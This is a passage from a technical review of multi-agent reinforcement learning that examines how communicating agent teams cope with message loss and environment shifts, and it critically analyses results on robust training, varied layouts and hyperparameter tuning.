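Here n is the number of training samples, σ limits how widely the loss varies, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. D measures how far training has moved the distribution of the networks' parameters from a prior distribution. It equals 1 if the two are the same and grows as the agents specialise. (The simplification follows the paper's proof, because the printed definition of D has an extra factor in its exponent.)

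Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, so that σ can be 0.5, and let n be 10,000 and δ be 0.05. With D = 1, the error is at most about 0.045. With D = 100, the limit is about 0.45, which is of little use for a loss that can't exceed 1. The team would need 100 times as many samples to restore the tighter limit.

The bound assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. The "unseen environmental states" that Xiao and colleagues say it covers are states the training sample missed, not states from a changed environment. If blocked aisles became more common, the team's loss could rise by any amount without contradicting the bound.

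The samples are also simpler than a warehouse robot's experience. Each consists of an agent's local state and the desired outcome, whereas the robot's observations form a sequence that depends on its earlier actions. The samples don't include a partner's messages, so the bound doesn't cover a partner with a different protocol.

### When messages stop arriving

The channel can change after training, for example when robots move into a building with poor radio reception. Most communication methods assume instant, reliable delivery and unlimited bandwidth, according to a survey by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

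Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors*, tested teams with frozen policies on channels that lose messages. In one task, slow predators with a limited view must catch a faster prey. In the harshest test, message loss depends on the distance between agents, and there is almost no communication.

Their method trains agents with a model of message loss, which they call a prior. By default it drops 20% of messages at random. The method also changes the reward r:

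r̃ = r + α · (influence of delivered messages) − β · (influence of lost messages)

Influence is an estimate of the mutual information between a message and the receiver's action, and α and β are weights. Agents receive a bonus when their actions depend on messages that arrived and a penalty when their actions depend on messages that didn't. The table gives average rewards for teams of three and nine predators.

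| Team | Three, no loss | Three, heavy loss | Nine, no loss | Nine, heavy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with every message delivered | 75.9 | 1.5 | 83.4 | 5.8 |
| Trained with 20% of messages dropped | 70.3 | 68.7 | 77.7 | 21.0 |
| Dropped messages plus the changed reward | 134.7 | 138.0 | 78.2 | 83.2 |
| Listed as having no communication | 5.2 | 71.2 | 7.2 | 17.5 |

The teams trained on a perfect channel kept almost none of their reward under heavy message loss. With three predators, dropping messages during training was enough to prevent this, and the changed reward improved performance both with and without message loss. With nine predators, the team trained with dropped messages kept only 27% of its original reward, while the team with the changed reward kept all of its own.

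The last row is puzzling, because losing messages shouldn't affect a team that doesn't communicate. Yang and colleagues write that this team did worst in every test, which doesn't match their own figures. Its agents may have trained with blank messages but received real ones in the test, in which case heavy loss would have brought their inputs closer to those they had trained on.

If so, three predators can earn about 71 without communicating, and a perfect channel adds only about 5. The team trained on that channel would then have come to depend on messages that barely improved its performance, and it did far worse without them than a team that had never used any. The row for nine predators fits this explanation less well, since that team's reward remained low even under heavy loss.

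In two other tasks, the researchers replaced the random 20% message loss in training with the same kind of loss used in the test. This improved the results in all six comparisons, but it also removed the distribution shift in the channel.

All these figures appear to come from one training run per method. The published deviations describe variation across 100 test episodes, not across runs. This is a serious limitation for learned communication because, in the task with the two robot arms, results from the same method fell into either a low or a high cluster depending on the random seed.

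## Changing the training conditions instead of the messages

Three predators trained with a fifth of their messages dropped still hunted well when almost no messages arrived. Changing the training might also help a team cope with changes in its environment, such as blocked aisles and moved shelves. If a team overfits because its training environments are too alike, experimenters can train it on more varied ones, or train it to do well in the worst environment within some distance of the original. Neither approach needs messages, so both are alternatives to communication for coping with change.

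### Training on many layouts

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents in pairs on many different layouts, a procedure they call CEC. Their main test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver food together. Their generator could produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different kitchens, all solvable. The comparison agents trained in a single kitchen, and two of their training methods, FCP and E3T, are designed to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. Every agent trained for three billion steps, with six runs per method.

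In 100 kitchens that none of the agents had seen, the FCP and E3T agents scored zero every time, and CEC did significantly better than all the single-kitchen methods. CEC also had a higher average than the other agents in the five standard kitchens, although only those agents had trained there.

These tests changed the partner as well as the kitchen, because each pair combined agents from different training runs. A simpler game, in which two agents have to reach different goal squares, helps separate the effects of the two changes. Agents that train on one layout tend to settle on a convention such as "red goes up". FCP agents coped fairly well with new partners on their own layout but failed when the squares moved, so the new layout itself hurt their performance. CEC agents scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout they had not trained on, where perfect play would score 0.955. These scores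 don't measure how well the original partners work together on a new layout, which is what a warehouse operator would want to know after moving the shelves.

The CEC agents also needed memory. Without a recurrent layer, they never earned a positive reward in the simpler game. This fits the epistemic POMDP, in which an agent has to work out during the episode which environment it is in.

Training on varied conditions has drawbacks. When Jha and colleagues trained CEC agents for another 100 million steps in one kitchen, the agents scored higher there but lower in new kitchens. A team that keeps learning after a change could lose some generality in the same way. Adding E3T's randomised partners to CEC cut the score in the standard kitchens from 130.5 to 28.2, probably because the agents needed larger networks or more training to handle both kinds of variety.

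Varied layouts are also unlikely to make message codes more standard across training runs. Varied training discourages a rule like "red goes up", which fails when the goals move, but not a code in which symbol 1 means "left", which works in every layout as long as both partners use it. The drones and vehicles from different training runs would probably still misunderstand each other after training on more varied terrain.

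### Preparing for the worst case

Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, train in one environment but prepare for others near it. These others form an uncertainty set. If P⁰ gives the probabilities of what happens next in the training environment, one version of the set contains every environment of the form

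P = (1 − ρ) · P⁰ + ρ · ν

Here ν can be any distribution over what happens next, and ρ, the radius of the set, lies between 0 and 1. The team maximises its return in the worst environment in the set.

The choice of radius matters, as the earlier example of an aisle that is blocked 10% of the time shows. In the worst environment within radius ρ, the aisle is blocked with probability 0.1 + 0.9ρ, and entering earns 0.8 − 1.8ρ on average. With ρ = 0.2, entering earns 0.44, so the robot enters. With ρ = 0.5, entering would lose 0.1, so the robot waits. Waiting protects it if the blockage rate rises to 70%, but if the rate stays at 10%, the robot gives up an average reward of 0.8 at every attempt.

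Qu and colleagues build this idea into value factorisation, the family of methods that includes QMIX. These methods learn a value for the team's joint action by combining one value per agent. VDN, the simplest of them, adds the agents' values. All these methods combine the values so that the team gets its best joint action when each agent picks its own highest-valued action, which requires no messages.

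Pessimism can break this property. In an example from the paper, two agents each choose action 1 or 2 in one of two possible environments.

| Joint action | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2, 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The safest joint choices are 1, 1 and 2, 2. But if each agent ranks its actions by its own worst case, the first picks 2 and the second picks 1, which guarantees only 0.6. Qu and colleagues instead evaluate every agent's actions in one shared environment, the one that is worst for the team. In the example, the first environment favours 2, 1 and the second favours 1, 2, so neither would work as the shared environment. The theory assumes a richer set of environments, which would also contain one with all the values in the last column.

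### A changed target that works like a lower discount factor

The robust algorithm differs from ordinary QMIX mainly in its learning target, the number toward which each update moves the team's value:

ordinary target = r + γ · Q(h′, a′)

robust target = r + γ(1 − ρ) · Q(h′, a′)

Here h′ is what the agents have observed and done by the next step, and a′ is their best joint action at that point. The formula assumes that the worst possible state has a value of zero, so the fraction ρ of outcomes that goes wrong adds nothing.

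The robust target is identical to the ordinary one with a lower discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and ρ is 0.1, the new factor is 0.891, and a reward ten steps away counts for 0.32 of its value instead of 0.90. Tuning the discount factor of plain QMIX could therefore produce the same algorithm without any theory of robustness.

A second version of the set limits the total variation distance from P⁰, which measures how much probability has moved between outcomes. In the worst environment, probability ρ moves from the best outcomes to the zero-valued state. Suppose the next state is worth 10 or 2 with equal probability, and ρ is 0.1. The ordinary average is 6, the first version gives 5.4 and the second gives 5.0. If the next state were certain to be worth 6, both would give 5.4. The second version therefore penalises risky actions more heavily than safe ones with the same average, which a lower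 discount factor alone can't do.

### Tests with noisy positions and new climates

For their StarCraft test, Qu and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX teams on 3s_vs_5z, a hard map from the first version of the benchmark, and then added random noise to the enemy positions that each agent observed. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.75 on normalised positions. If these positions run from −1 to 1, errors of this size would often put an enemy on the wrong side of the agent. Each setting had five runs.

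Robust training with a small radius significantly raised the win rate under noise. As the radius grew, the gain increased and then shrank, which is consistent with a large radius making the team too cautious. Qu and colleagues present the win rates only in charts.

The paper also proves that a robust team's estimated value is a lower bound on the value it can achieve in any environment in the set. This guarantee doesn't cover the StarCraft test, so the improvement there is an experimental result only. In every environment in the set, the original next observation must keep at least 1 − ρ of its probability, but the noise in the StarCraft test alters the observation whenever an enemy is in view.

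Qu and colleagues give exact scores for a second task, in which agents heat and cool the zones of a building. The teams trained on Tucson weather. One test used a later season in Tucson, and another a later season in New York. The table gives normalised returns over five runs, with standard errors in brackets.

| Test and method | Ordinary training | Robust, first version | Robust, total variation |
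|---|---|---|---|
| New season, VDN | 0.877 (0.012) | 0.869 (0.013) | 0.898 (0.008) |
| New season, QMIX | 0.895 (0.008) | 0.911 (0.005) | 0.916 (0.006) |
| New season, QTRAN | 0.816 (0.036) | 0.825 (0.028) | 0.861 (0.006) |
| New season and city, VDN | 0.440 (0.040) | 0.551 (0.039) | 0.627 (0.049) |
| New season and city, QMIX | 0.478 (0.052) | 0.500 (0.075) | 0.520 (0.048) |
| New season and city, QTRAN | 0.654 (0.066) | 0.682 (0.026) | 0.733 (0.026) |

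The total variation version did better than ordinary training in all six comparisons. Its largest lead, 0.187 for VDN in New York, is about three times the standard error. The lead for QMIX in the new season is about twice its standard error, and the other four leads are less than 1.5 times theirs.

Two details make it harder to credit these results to robustness. First, Qu and colleagues chose the radius by testing teams in two other climates, so the robust teams had some information about shifted environments, while the ordinary teams had no radius to tune. Second, rewards in this task are never positive, so zero is the best possible value instead of the worst. If the future is worth −100 and ρ is 0.1, the first version's target counts it as −90, which is more optimistic than the ordinary target. Unless the code shifts the rewards before training, which the paper doesn't mention, any gain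 from that version comes from something other than caution.

The same experiments include a competing robust method, GroupDR, which trained on five climates using an estimate of the worst reward across them. It scored lower than ordinary training in five of the six comparisons. Training on several environments therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, although GroupDR's reward estimates may have caused its low scores.

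### Robustness to one disturbance at a time

A team that copes with noisy positions may still fail when its actions go wrong. Li and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) tested teams on 18 tasks with robot hands, drones, traffic and power grids. They trained about 3,060 teams and scored each one in 27 settings with its policies frozen, which gives the reported total of 82,620 experiments. One setting had no disturbance, 13 measured robustness and 13 measured resilience.

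Robustness here is the team's return during a disturbance. Resilience is its return after the disturbance ends, starting from the state the disturbance left the team in. For warehouse robots with faulty sensors, robustness would be the number of deliveries they make with those sensors, and resilience would be the number they make after a repair, starting from wherever their errors had taken them. Shraga and colleagues, by contrast, measured resilience while the environment stayed changed.

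A team can have one property without the other. In one task, the drones could not hold their positions at their goals while their observations contained errors, but they flew to them normally once the errors stopped. In another, the drones coped with more and larger obstacles but overshot the goal when they started close to it, because they had trained from farther away.

The disturbances affected observations, actions or the environment. A team's robustness to one disturbance predicted its robustness to others in the same category better than to those in a different category (p < .001). Robustness to small disturbances of all agents also poorly predicted robustness to a large disturbance of one agent (p < .05). Li and colleagues call the categories "uncorrelated", but their test shows only that the correlations differ. The test also seems to count each pair of disturbances twice, since its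 degrees of freedom imply 156 correlations and 13 disturbances form only 78 pairs. Counting each pair once would weaken the evidence, especially for the comparison between disturbing one agent and disturbing all of them.

### Settings can matter as much as messages

Li and colleagues also varied 15 training settings, usually one at a time. In 9 of the 18 tasks, the settings affected performance more than the choice among three algorithms did. In the most sensitive tasks, adjusting a single setting could change cooperative performance by 190%, robustness by 1,123% and resilience by 1,058%. These percentages are relative to the default team's improvement over an untrained team, so they can be very large when the default team learned little.

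Three settings deserve particular attention in studies of communication.

- **Parameter sharing** gives all agents the same network. It reduced performance on average, but the effect depended on the task. In a small StarCraft battle, MAPPO teams earned 18.62 with sharing and 11.58 without it. In HalfCheetah, where agents control different joints of a simulated robot, they earned 19,273 with sharing and 28,280 without it.
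- **Early stopping** keeps the best version of a team found during training instead of the last. It improved the results, but partly by construction, because the researchers picked the version with the highest combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience.
- **The critic's learning rate** worked best when it was higher than the actor's. Many codebases set the two equal.

With the best settings for each task, cooperation improved by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same measures. Tuning may also raise performance without raising retention. If a team earned 10 normally and 6 under a disturbance, the average gains in cooperation and robustness would raise those scores to about 15.3 and 8.1, and its retention would fall from 0.60 to 0.53.

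By comparison, the warehouse robots with combined messages delivered 16% more shelves than the silent robots in training and 8% more under Shelf-Shift. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, but tuning can produce differences of that size. More exploration improved the PPO-based teams of Li and colleagues, and the warehouse team with combined messages had the higher entropy coefficient. Tuning is a harder explanation to support for the largest result in Cleanup, where the communicating team earned about 15 times as much as the silent one after the change. Tuning had effects that large only in the most sensitive tasks.

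A fair comparison needs equal tuning and the same rule for choosing each team's final version. If the researchers tune on changed environments, they should test both teams on changed environments that were not used for tuning.

### Combining variety with messages

To test whether messages add anything to varied training, an experimenter needs four teams, one for each combination of messages or no messages and narrow or varied training environments. Jha and colleagues gave their agents no message channel. In the TACTIC experiments, only the communication networks were trained at varied sight ranges, and Lee and colleagues varied the obstacles for every team. None of these three studies includes all four teams, although others may. Qu and colleagues don't describe such a comparison either, but they cite a 2010 method by Kwak and colleagues that combines uncertainty about the environment with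 occasional messages.

Suppose that, after a change, the narrowly trained teams earn a reward of 6 without messages and 8 with them. If the teams with varied training earn 10 either way, varied training has made the messages unnecessary. If they earn 10 without messages and 13 with them, messages help more after varied training than after narrow training.

The aisle example suggests the second outcome is possible. When the aisle was blocked 10% of the time, the partner's report added only 0.1 to the average reward. Suppose the aisle is instead blocked 10% of the time in half of the training episodes and 70% in the other half. A robot that always enters earns 0.2 on average, and one that acts on reports earns 0.6, so the report is now worth 0.4, four times as much as before. A silent robot that could tell from memory which kind of episode it was in would earn at most 0.4, but a report would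 still be worth 0.2, twice its original value.
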